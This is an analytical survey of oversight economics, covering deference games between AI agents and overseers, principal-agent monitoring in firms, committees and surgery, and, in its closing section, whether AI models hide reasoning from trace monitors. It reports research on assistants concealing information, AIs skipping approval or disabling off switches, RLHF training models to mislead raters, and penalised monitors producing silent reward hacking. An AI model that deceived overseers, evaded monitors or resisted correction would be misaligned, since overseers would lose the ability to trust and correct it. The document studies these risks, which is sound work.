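Giving either the overseer or the AI more information never lowers the payoff from their best pair of strategies. As with a lone overseer, a player who learns more can always add noise to the information and act as before. This is a two-player version of Blackwell's theorem, and it follows from a result in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010). The earlier result of Bassan and colleagues covers common-payoff games because in those games one combination of payoffs is best for every player.

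With two players, "more informative" has to mean that each player could recreate their poorer information by adding noise to their richer information, perhaps with the help of a shared coin toss. It isn't enough that someone who saw both players' information could do it. Suppose a task depends on two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and acting is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the overseer sees one number and the AI sees the other, they can average at most 3/4. If the AI sees nothing and the overseer learns only whether the numbers differ, they can average 1. Together they have less information in the second case, but the overseer has the part that matters for the decision.

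### The file-deletion example

Garber and colleagues use a small example to show how deference can fall while the payoff rises. A user wants an AI assistant to delete some files by running a piece of code. The computer's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely. Only the AI sees the type of code. Not running the code gives 0, and running it gives:

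| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user, the overseer, sees only the first digit of the version. If it is 2, running the code is always right. If it is 1, running the code loses on average, whichever types of code the AI asks about, so the user blocks it. The AI does best to wait with either type of code. With code A, waiting gives a total of +3 across the three versions, while running it without asking gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. With code B, waiting gives +3 and running it without asking gives 1. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

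Now the user sees the full version number. Under the best pair of strategies, the AI runs code A without asking and waits with code B, while the user blocks version 1.0 and approves the other two. Code A contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 and code B contributes 3 + 3 = 6, so the expected payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3. But the AI now waits in only one of its two cases.

The AI stops asking about code A because the user's new rule is wrong for it. The user now blocks 1.0 and approves 1.1, which is right for code B, where the stakes are higher. For code A, this rule blocks a gain of 1 and approves a loss of 2. The user can't use a different rule for each type because they can't tell the two apart. When the user saw only the first digit, they blocked both 1.0 and 1.1. That gave up the gain of 1 but avoided the loss of 2, so asking about code A was worthwhile.

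Garber and colleagues explain the general pattern in terms of which outcomes the AI and the overseer can reach together. With the full version number, they can run the code in every cell except the one worth −5, which they couldn't do before. The AI waits less to reach that outcome here, but in other games it has to wait more to reach a newly available outcome.

| What the user sees | What the AI does | What the user approves | Expected payoff |
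|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | Always waits | 2.0 | 1 |
| Full version | Always waits, because a rule requires it | 1.1 and 2.0 | 7/6 |
| Full version | Runs A, waits with B | 1.1 and 2.0 | 4/3 |
| Full version and code type | Always waits | Every cell with a gain | 5/3 |

The second row shows that a rule against acting alone would keep half of the gain from better information. The last row shows that the conflict between payoff and deference disappears if the AI can tell the user which type of code it has.

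Partial communication may not be enough, though. In another of the paper's games, the AI sees one of three facts, one common and two rare. If it can't send messages, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell the user which rare fact it has seen, and acts alone when it sees the common one. The rare facts can be as rare as we like, so this small improvement in communication can take the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. With three messages, it can report any of the three facts, and always waiting is optimal again.

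Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In a third game, an AI that fixes bugs can tell whether a program has few, some or many of them, and it waits for the programmer unless there are many. If it can no longer distinguish "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

### Overseers who ignore why they were asked

In these games the overseer may need to infer something from the fact that the AI asked. For example, if the AI asks only about code B, the overseer can infer from a request that the code is B. Garber and colleagues also study an overseer who ignores this and judges each request only on what they see for themselves. With such an overseer, more information can lower the payoff itself.

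The payoffs below come from the paper's proof, but the servers are a made-up example. An AI agent wants to run a script on a test, staging or production server. Only the overseer can see which server it is, and only the AI can see which of two types of script it is. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Server | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Test | +1 | +1 |
| Staging | +2 | −3 |
| Production | −4 | −4 |

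Suppose the overseer's dashboard shows only whether the server is a production server. Scripts on the test and staging servers are worth +1/4 on average, so the overseer approves those and blocks scripts on the production server. In response, the AI asks about script A and drops script B. Script A then runs on the test and staging servers, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

An improved dashboard names the exact server. The overseer sees that scripts on staging are worth −1/2 on average and blocks them. The AI's best response is to ask every time. Only scripts on the test server then go ahead, so the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. The AI defers more, but the outcome is worse. If the overseer had reasoned that the AI asks only about script A, they could have approved that script on staging and kept the payoff at 1/2.

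Many real overseers probably don't reason that well. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't agree on a strategy in advance tended to think only one or two steps ahead about other players. They also prove that finding the best pair of strategies is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every large case. Giving the AI more information is still safe with this kind of overseer, because the overseer's behaviour is fixed and the AI faces an ordinary decision problem.

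### Assistants that withhold information

An AI may also be able to choose what the overseer sees. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that fully shares the user's goals would ever hide something from the user.

Informing the overseer would often make a well-meaning AI defer more. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine with logging turned off. The installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the user's best choice is not to run it, which gains 0. With a log, the user runs it only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on first. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no private information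 never needs to hide anything.

An assistant with private information can sometimes help the user most by hiding options. In another example, the user asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, but only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list, so its best policy is to remove every incompatible version. If only one of four available versions is compatible, this raises the chance that a user picking at random succeeds from 25% to 100%.

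Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if it gives the user a less informative signal than another action with otherwise the same effects. Removing an entry, considered on its own, fits this definition because anybody with the full list could cross the entry out. But choosing the right entries to cross out requires knowing which versions are compatible, so a user who knows the assistant's policy learns something from the filtered list that the full list doesn't contain. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do.

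Concealment is hard to recognise from a single screen, because an assistant that removes incompatible packages and one that removes evidence of its own failures both produce a shorter list. To tell them apart, an overseer has to know the rule behind the omissions. If the assistant can also send messages with no effort or delay, it no longer needs to remove anything. Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

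In one of their examples, the assistant's policy as a whole does interfere, and many users would call it lying. A user must choose between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant must later choose for the user between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips, without knowing which the user prefers. If it makes the first choice look like a choice between the two kinds, the user's answer will reveal the preference. A wrong first choice lowers the user's payoff by at most 1 and a correct later choice raises it by 10, so the trick increases the total. The assistant doesn't need the trick if the user can simply state the preference.

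Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a user picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. The user sees one of them, and the assistant may see the other. The assistant's only possible action is to hide products. When it had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. As it knew more, the best number of products to hide rose, but only up to a point, because the user's information about a hidden product goes unused. When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself.

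### A manual that does worse than its summary

People who make mistakes give an assistant another reason to withhold information, even if it knows nothing that the user couldn't see. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(choose a) = exp(β × value of a) / Σ exp(β × value of each option)

If two options differ in value by x, the user picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βx)), so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same model for their imperfect person, except that a larger β makes their person less rational.

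In the example, a user has to run a command with one of two settings. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual reveals which setting is right and how much it is worth. A short summary reveals only which is right, so its average worth is 4. With β = 1, the expected payoffs are:

manual: ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 ≈ 3.86

summary: 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93

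A user with the summary thinks that 4 is at stake every time and picks the right setting 98.2% of the time. A user with the manual almost always picks the right setting when 7 is at stake, but half the time learns that only 1 is at stake and then picks the wrong setting 27% of the time.

The manual does worse only because users learn from it when a mistake would matter little, and they choose less carefully in those cases. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that the manual is easier to misread, but their formula does not include length or difficulty. The result reverses for less reliable users. At β = 0.5, the manual gives 3.71 and the summary 3.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that when β is small enough, extra information never hurts in a single decision of this kind. When β is large, withholding information helps if the information concerns only how much better the best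 option is, but not if it could change which option is best.

The example shows that, under a common model of human error, a summary can work better than a manual, though here the difference is less than 2%. It doesn't show that real users behave this way, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests on people to future work.

### What has to hold for the payoff guarantee

The guarantee concerns the best pair of strategies, which the two sides still have to find. In the file-deletion example with the full version number, suppose the AI runs code B without asking but waits for approval to run code A, while the user approves versions 1.0 and 2.0 and blocks 1.1. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but the payoff is only 5/6, less than the 1 they got when the user saw only the first digit. The extra information makes a better pair of strategies possible, but also a worse one in which they could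 get stuck.

Each side also needs to know what the other will do. Suppose a developer updates the AI on the assumption that users now see the full version, but one user still sees only the first digit and blocks everything that starts with 1. The AI runs code A unasked, and the payoff is again 5/6. If the user gets the full version and the AI doesn't know, it keeps waiting and the payoff is 7/6. The second case fits a more general result from Neyman (1991), *The positive value of information*. Even when players have different goals, a player who alone becomes better informed can't end up worse off, as long as we treat the cases with and without the information as parts of one larger game.

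Garber and colleagues assume that asking is free, but real requests take up an overseer's time. When the user sees only the first digit, waiting with code A is worth only 1/3 more on average than running it. If each request lowers the payoff by more than that, the AI should stop asking about code A even before anyone improves the user's information. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), every request lowers the payoff and every intervention lowers it further, so a request that the overseer approves without intervening is a pure loss. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also treats oversight as limited and studies when to use it.

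Garber and colleagues also limit the game to a single round. Over several rounds, an AI might have other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it could then have a reason to disable its off switch, gather that information, and only then decide whether the action is a good idea. Emmons and colleagues allow many rounds, and their result about whole policies still holds, but they don't study off switches.

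Nobody has shown that deployed AI systems behave like the ones in these games. Garber and colleagues say it is an open question whether their examples resemble common situations.

### Does less deference matter if the payoff rises?

If the payoff table is correct, it's hard to object to an AI that asks less and gets better results. In the file-deletion example, the user would choose this arrangement too. Garber and colleagues reply that a model's payoff may leave out things people care about, and that an AI that avoids oversight to maximise an incomplete payoff is worrying even if it maximises that payoff perfectly.

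Suppose we change one cell, so that running code A on version 1.1 destroys a backup and is really worth −20. The user knows this, but the AI still believes it is worth −2. When the user sees only the first digit, the mistake does no harm, because the AI waits and the user blocks everything on 1.1, so the payoff is still 1. When the user sees the full version, the AI runs code A without asking, so the user has no chance to prevent the damage despite knowing about it. The true payoff is then (1 − 20 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 ≈ −1.67.

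A rule that the AI must always wait would bring the payoff back to 1, because the user would block version 1.1. If the AI's table is correct, the same rule lowers the payoff from 4/3 to 7/6, a loss of 1/6. The rule is therefore worth having if the chance of this particular error is more than 1 in 17, or about 6%. For a less severe error, the chance would have to be higher. If the user shared the AI's mistake, the rule wouldn't help, because the user would approve version 1.1 anyway.

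An AI that gave the error its true probability, and knew that the user could recognise the error, would make the same calculation and wait without a rule requiring it to. This is the original argument of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that an AI should defer because it may be wrong about what people want. They add that an AI too confident in its estimates will be hard to correct, and one with too little confidence will be of little use. A rule that forces the AI to wait is most valuable when the AI's developers can't tell whether its confidence is justified.

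## When does watching an agent's actions make the agent perform worse?

In the previous section's games, the AI and the overseer wanted the same outcome. Economists more often study a principal and an agent whose aims differ, because the agent also wants something else, such as less work or a better reputation. If the principal watches closely, the agent may work harder, but may also avoid risks or neglect whatever the principal can't see. The agents in this section are people, and the next section covers whether AI models react the same way.

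### The case for watching

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works at it and 0.4 if the agent doesn't. The agent's utility is the square root of the pay, minus 2 for the effort of working, and another job would give a utility of 3. If the principal sees only the result, the cheapest contract that gets the agent to work pays 36 for success and 1 for failure:

working: 0.8 × √36 + 0.2 × √1 − 2 = 3

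not working: 0.4 × √36 + 0.6 × √1 = 3

The average pay is then 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 1 = 29. A principal who can also see whether the agent works can pay a flat 25 for working and nothing otherwise. The agent's utility is still 3, but the principal saves 4 on average because the agent no longer needs compensation for the risk of bad luck.

When an agent's pay can depend on everything the principal observes, more information about the agent never hurts the principal and usually helps, because the principal can always write a contract that ignores the extra signal. The same reasoning applies to Blackwell's lone overseer. Holmström (1979) proved this general result, and Prat (2005) starts from it in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*.

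But this requires the principal to commit in advance to how pay will depend on each observation, which few employers can do. Much of what people gain from good work is a promotion or a better job later, which depends on what someone concludes about their ability. An employer can't promise to draw no conclusions from what it has seen.

### An expert with a reputation to protect

Prat studies an expert who cares only about appearing competent. The paper's example is abstract, so suppose the expert is a technician who repairs machines. Each fault is equally likely to be in the hardware or the software, and the machine works again only if the technician repairs the right one. Half the technicians are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. A good technician's tests always identify a hardware fault, but are no better than a coin toss when the fault is in the software. A bad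 technician's tests are always a coin toss.

A technician who follows the tests repairs three quarters of hardware faults on average, and half of software faults, so the machine works 5/8 of the time. The principal may see only whether the machine works, which is information about the consequence, or may also see which repair the technician chose, which is information about the action. If technicians follow their tests, Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

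| What the principal sees | Probability that the technician is good |
|---|---|
| The machine works | 3/5 |
| The machine doesn't work | 1/3 |
| A hardware repair that works | 2/3 |
| A hardware repair that fails | 1/2 |
| A software repair that works | 1/2 |
| A software repair that fails | 0 |

(Prat's paper has 2/5 in the second row, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The last row is 0 because a good technician never misses a hardware fault. Whatever the result, a hardware repair makes the technician look at least as good as a software repair would.

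Now consider a technician whose tests point to the software. The tests are right with probability 2/3 in this case. If the principal sees only the result, the technician can expect these beliefs:

software repair: 2/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.51

hardware repair: 1/3 × 3/5 + 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.42

The technician does better by following the tests. If the principal also sees the repair, the order reverses:

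software repair: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.33

hardware repair: 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.56

So every technician repairs the hardware, and the machine works only half the time. The principal also learns nothing about ability, because good and bad technicians now behave identically. Prat proves that no equilibrium in this example gives the principal any information once the action is visible.

The lost information also hurts the principal's later hiring decisions. Suppose the principal can replace the technician before one last job, when nobody has a reputation left to protect. A principal who saw only the first result keeps the technician after a success and hires a new one after a failure, and the last machine works 64.1% of the time. A principal who watched the first repair has no basis for choosing, and the last machine works 62.5% of the time.

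Watching does no harm if both actions can make a technician look good. If good technicians could identify at least three quarters of software faults, an honest software repair would no longer damage a technician's reputation so much. Technicians would follow their tests even with the principal watching, and the principal would learn more about them than from results alone. Prat shows that revealing the action hurts the principal only when one action is a much stronger sign of high ability than the other. In those cases, the principal would also learn most by looking after the job is done, so a promise not to look is hard to keep. The section on informing overseers without these harms covers how to make such a promise binding.

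The principal can also watch only some of the time. If the principal always sees the result and checks the repair at random, the technician in the example keeps following the tests as long as the principal checks no more than two jobs in seven. At that rate, the expected gain from conforming on checked jobs equals the expected loss on the others. If the principal sees the result only half the time, the limit falls to two jobs in thirteen. Prat proves more generally that the more visible the consequences are, the more of the actions a principal can safely observe. This is because only the fear of failure stops an expert from conforming, and that fear is weaker when failures are less likely to be seen.

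Prat therefore predicts that institutions will keep decisions secret until their consequences are known. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. Prat also cites Lakonishok and colleagues (1992), who found that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did, even though professionals watched the pension funds more closely. Mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns, while companies with pension plans ask fund managers to explain their strategies. The pattern fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

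Much modern monitoring is the kind that worries Prat. Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent* reviewed management research and found that monitoring had shifted from an organisation's results to the detailed activities of individuals. An AI agent's monitoring log is also mostly a record of actions.

The technician doesn't know their own ability, and this affects how they respond to being watched. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, summarise models in which experts do know how good they are. Some of these experts take unusual positions to look clever, and they do so more when their positions are public. Publicity can therefore push decisions toward or away from unusual positions, depending on what the audience takes as a sign of talent.

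### Effort, initiative and commitment

Conformity is only one of the ways in which closer observation can backfire. It can also reduce effort, although the best-known model of this has a more mixed message than people sometimes suppose. In Holmström (1999), people work hard now so that others will think them able later. Hansen and colleagues give the formula for how hard they work. With only one later period and no discounting, the reward for a little extra effort is

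hₑ / (h + hₑ)

where h is the precision of what observers already know about the person's ability and hₑ is the precision with which they can measure output. If both are 1, the reward is 1/2. Tripling the precision of the output measure raises it to 3/4, so better measurement of the work makes people work harder. Tripling what observers already know about ability lowers it to 1/4, because people have less left to prove. A principal who gives an ability test before the job starts may get less effort, while one who measures the job itself more accurately gets more.

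Measuring performance more precisely doesn't always help either. Prat reports that Dewatripont and colleagues (1999) found examples in which agents work harder when the principal sees a coarser signal of their performance instead of the performance itself.

Information can also weaken a threat. Prat cites a model by Crémer (1995) in which the two sides can renegotiate their contract, so the principal can't credibly promise to be harsh. For example, suppose an employee succeeds with probability 0.9 by working and 0.5 by not working, the effort is equivalent to losing 1, and keeping the job is worth 4. An employer who can't find out why a task failed dismisses anyone who fails. Working is then worth an extra 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is more than the effort of 1, so the employee works. But if the employer can find out the reason and learns that this employee is able, it will keep the employee even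 after a failure, because dismissing an able employee would hurt the employer. The employee foresees this and stops working.

Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe how a subordinate loses initiative when the boss is more likely to find a good project. In a simple version of their model, the boss finds one with probability E, and the subordinate finds one with probability e through effort that reduces their payoff by e²/2. The subordinate gains 1 if their own project goes ahead, but a boss who has found a project always chooses it. The subordinate's search therefore matters only when the boss has found nothing, so their best level of effort is e = 1 − E.

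When the boss becomes better informed, so that E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the subordinate cuts effort from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance that either finds a project falls from 84% to 76%. The boss's chance of getting a suitable project falls from 78% to 74% if the subordinate's project suits the boss 90% of the time, but rises from 52% to 68% if it does so only half the time. Close supervision does the most damage when the boss and subordinate already want nearly the same thing, which is when the boss has least reason to supervise.

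A subordinate who knows what the boss thinks may also repeat it. In a model by Prendergast (1993), which Prat summarises, a boss has some evidence of their own and pays the subordinate based on the subordinate's report. The subordinate slants the report towards the boss's evidence. Pay that doesn't depend on the report makes the subordinate honest but removes the reason to investigate.

### What gets measured

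A principal that rewards what it can measure may draw effort away from everything else, which is the main idea of Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper on jobs with several parts. A company that pays reviewers for each case they close gives them a reason to close cases quickly and check them less. It may do better to pay a flat salary, even though it gives up a usable measure of performance. Holmström and Milgrom show how to set rewards for the measured parts when the principal knows which parts it can't measure.

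A principal often doesn't know what information it lacks. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ask when agents would volunteer a better measure. One case they have in mind is AI regulation, because the companies that build AI systems also help evaluate them.

In the model, the agent knows what each job will cost to do, and the principal offers a price that the agent can accept or refuse. The agent can tell the principal about a metric related to the cost, but it must decide whether to do so before seeing any particular job, and it can't falsify the metric later.

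Suppose a contractor gets four equally common kinds of job, which cost 2, 4, 11 and 13 to do. Each job is worth 16 to the principal, and the contractor accepts any price that covers the cost.

| What the metric identifies | Best prices for the principal | Contractor's average profit | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 for every job | 0.5 | 6 |
| The two hardest kinds | 13 for those, 4 for the rest | 1 | 7.5 |
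| The easiest kind | 2 for that, 4 for the rest | 0 | 6.5 |

The principal gains from either metric, but the contractor volunteers only the one that identifies hard jobs. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that agents prefer to reveal metrics that strongly distinguish the hardest tasks from the rest, and to conceal those that distinguish the easiest. In their example, a university tells a government funder how many low-income students it admits but not how much it expects from private donors.

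Wang and colleagues also find that an agent may prefer to share a noisy version of a metric rather than hide it or reveal it exactly, and that both the agent and the principal can then be better off than if the agent had hidden it. Blackwell's theorem ranks the noisy metric below the exact one, but this ranking assumes the principal can get either one.

The model covers agents whose costs are private and whose only incentives are prices. An AI company that chooses which test results to publish also has other motives, such as attracting customers. But the model gives an evaluator a reason to ask which measures a company has *not* suggested.

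### Committees and legislators on the record

The best natural test of whether experts conform when watched comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had recorded meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and most members believed that nobody kept a record of the recordings. In October 1993 they learned that the staff had archived nearly verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones.

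The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen and colleagues tested this by comparing what 19 members said in the years before and after November 1993. They looked separately at the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, and the discussion of policy, in which members respond to the chairman's proposal.

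In the policy discussion, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but used 30% more words and 45% more numbers. This suggests that members had gone from arguing to reading out prepared remarks. In the discussion of the economy, they used 53% more numbers.

These averages could reflect changes in the economy, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with experienced ones, who have less need to prove themselves. In the policy discussion, members with about 20 years less experience reduced their statements by a further 34% and their questions by a further 52%. They also covered a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language, as Prat's model would suggest. But in the discussion of the economy, they cited more data and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests they prepared more thoroughly.

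To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members talked about later. The newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This is the best evidence here that publicity can help on balance, but it is indirect, because influence over topics doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

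The five-year delay may have limited the harm. Anyone who reads a transcript five years later also knows how the economy turned out, and in Prat's model, visible consequences discourage conformity.

The voting record is less favourable. According to Calomiris (2020), regional Federal Reserve Bank presidents dissented 241 times between 1957 and 2013, and the governors in Washington 208 times. But from 1994 to 2013 the governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes. Calomiris says that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, some of the real argument moved out of the meeting as the published record became more detailed. The transcripts may not be the cause, however, since much else about the committee changed over those decades.

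Publicity had a different effect on legislators in Vietnam, a one-party state. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) ran an experiment with the online newspaper VietnamNet, which created web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates to the National Assembly. Each page had transcripts of the delegate's speeches and a scorecard that the newspaper updated daily. The other 318 delegates in the study got no page. Malesky and colleagues then counted the questions that delegates asked ministers, and how many were critical.

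On average, the pages made no difference. But their effect was more negative in provinces with more internet subscriptions, where more people were likely to read the pages. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about eight subscriptions per 100 people, delegates with a page asked roughly one fewer question than those without, and the share of their questions that were critical fell by about 12 percentage points. They also gave more speeches on draft laws, which rarely embarrass anyone. At the next election, delegates with a page were about 10% less likely to keep their seats, mainly because officials didn't renominate them or gave them harder districts.

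*Sunshine works* (Anderson, 2013), a reply for the World Bank, argues that the results, correctly interpreted, predict a net benefit. The published figures partly support this. In the fullest version of the analysis, a web page changes the number of questions by 0.27 − 0.18 × (internet subscriptions per 100 people), which is positive below about 1.5 subscriptions. The average was about 1.3. Anderson says the predicted effect is positive but statistically insignificant for more than 80% of delegates. Internet access also wasn't random, so something else about the big cities might explain the results there.

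Anderson is right that the experiment doesn't show harm to the typical delegate. The evidence that delegates in the big cities became more cautious is suggestive, and their caution makes sense given who could punish them. Malesky and colleagues contrast Vietnam with Uganda, where members of parliament face competitive elections. In a pilot analysis there, Humphreys and Weinstein (2007) found that members randomly chosen to receive public scorecards were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. Ugandan voters could reward that effort, whereas in Vietnam party officials decided who could stand again, and they didn't want delegates to criticize ministers.

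### Surgeons and factory workers

Publishing results can also be unsafe, although Prat's distinction might suggest otherwise. American heart surgeons, for example, can influence their results by choosing their patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after bypass surgery, first for each hospital and then for each surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew more about their patients than the adjustment could capture.

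*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. It used data on every elderly Medicare patient who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but hospitals can't easily choose who arrives with a heart attack.

After the reports appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their hospital spending in the previous year, which was 4 to 5% lower. Heart attack patients as a whole were no healthier. More of them had bypass surgery, but only among those who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had been in hospital, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average rate of about 9%, and repeat heart attacks also became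 more common. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by 3 to 4%.

A researcher who looked only at surgery patients would have reached the opposite conclusion. Their death rate fell by about one percentage point, and earlier studies had credited the reports with improving care. Dranove and colleagues argue that the rate fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people.

The reports also did some good, because teaching hospitals, which probably provide better care on average, took a larger share of the sickest patients. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports left patients worse off overall. They stress that they measured only the first few years, and that surgeons and hospitals might improve in the longer run. They also suggest that reports should cover everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation, so that surgeons have less scope to choose healthier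 patients.

Factory workers may hide good methods as well as bad ones. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, combined a field experiment with reports from observers who took jobs at the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in China. The observers found that workers had invented faster ways of doing their tasks but used the official methods when managers were watching, to avoid explaining themselves. When Bernstein then put curtains around some of the production lines, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%.

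The factory still counted what each line produced, so managers could see the consequences without seeing every action, the arrangement that does better in Prat's model. But the workers had a different motive from the technician. They already knew which method worked better, and they gained by hiding it from people who might have stopped them. A curtain could just as easily hide a dangerous shortcut, especially one whose effects don't show up in the day's output.

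## Do AI systems change what they reveal when their reasoning is monitored?

The technicians, surgeons and delegates in the previous section changed their behaviour because the people watching could help or harm their careers. An AI model has no career, so watching it doesn't automatically give it a reason to behave differently. Monitoring can change its behaviour only if what the monitor learns gets back to the model, which can happen in two ways.

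Training can change what a model reveals in its reasoning. Developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If a monitor's verdict counts towards the score, training favours whatever the monitor doesn't flag. Choosing which model to release has a similar effect. A developer who trains several versions and releases the one that is flagged least often may be choosing the one that hides the most. Both effects can occur even if the model has no information about the monitor.

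The other is the model's own awareness of being monitored. Someone may tell it about the monitor, or it may infer from the setting that somebody is watching or testing it. This awareness changes what the overseer sees only if the model also tends to act differently under observation, perhaps because of its earlier training, and can control what it writes while still doing the task.

If neither applies, Blackwell's theorem holds, so an ideal monitor that reads both a model's reasoning trace and its actions does at least as well on average as one that sees only the actions.

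### What monitors gain from reading the reasoning

The monitor is usually another AI model, which alerts people or blocks an action when something looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, uses "monitorability" to describe how well such checks can work. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well an observer can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is doing its job properly.

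In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that in practical settings, monitors that could read a model's reasoning traces outperformed monitors that saw only its actions. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor. In one kind of test, the researchers gave the model a hint, and the monitor had to determine from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. They concluded that the leading models of the time were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

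In a 2026 incident outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions against the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its trace monitor would probably have caught these actions if it had been running. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites this as evidence of what overseers would lose without readable traces, though it relies on OpenAI's judgement of what its own tool would have done.

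Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring reasoning to work. The reasoning trace has to exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people have to be able to read it, it has to reflect the computation the model performed, the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and the trace has to add information beyond what can be learned from the model's actions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some evidence on these conditions, but that none had covered all five. Most of the published evidence also comes from the developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

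Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model's chain of thought might be a fragile source of information.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Concern about training began with the use of human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce what they prefer. Lang and colleagues (2024) showed in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when raters see only part of what the model did, training can favour a model that makes its results look better than they are, or one that wastes effort on impressing the raters.

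Suppose an agent's installations succeed half the time, and raters score each one by their estimate of the chance that it succeeded. An agent that reports every success and failure gets an average score of 0.5. If it stays silent about failures, and raters assume that an unreported installation has a 90% chance of having succeeded, its average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95. Training on these scores rewards silence, even though no more installations succeed. If raters knew that the agent was silent only about failures, they would score silence as 0, and the agent would gain nothing by it.

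In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave human raters only a few minutes to check each answer from a model. After the models were trained on human feedback, raters were more likely to judge the models' answers correct, but the answers weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks.

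It would help these raters to see whether the installation had worked, because the agent would then gain nothing by staying silent. The kind of information matters, because the agent can't easily fake a working installation but does write its own reasoning trace. Scoring the trace therefore teaches the agent to write a different one.

### Penalising what the trace reveals

Suppose a model in training does 90% of its coding tasks honestly. It cheats on 9.5% and says so in its trace, and cheats on 0.5% without mentioning it. Honest work passes the tests half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and cheating always passes, for a reward of 1. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. The share of each behaviour b after training is then proportional to

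P₀(b) × exp(k × r(b))

where P₀ is its share at the start, r is its reward and k measures how hard the training pushes. The table compares a monitor whose findings stay out of the reward with one that cuts the reward to 0 whenever the trace admits cheating.

| Training | Honest | Cheats openly | Cheats silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Light (k = 4), monitor only reads | 54.9% | 42.8% | 2.3% |
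| Light, monitor penalises | 94.8% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
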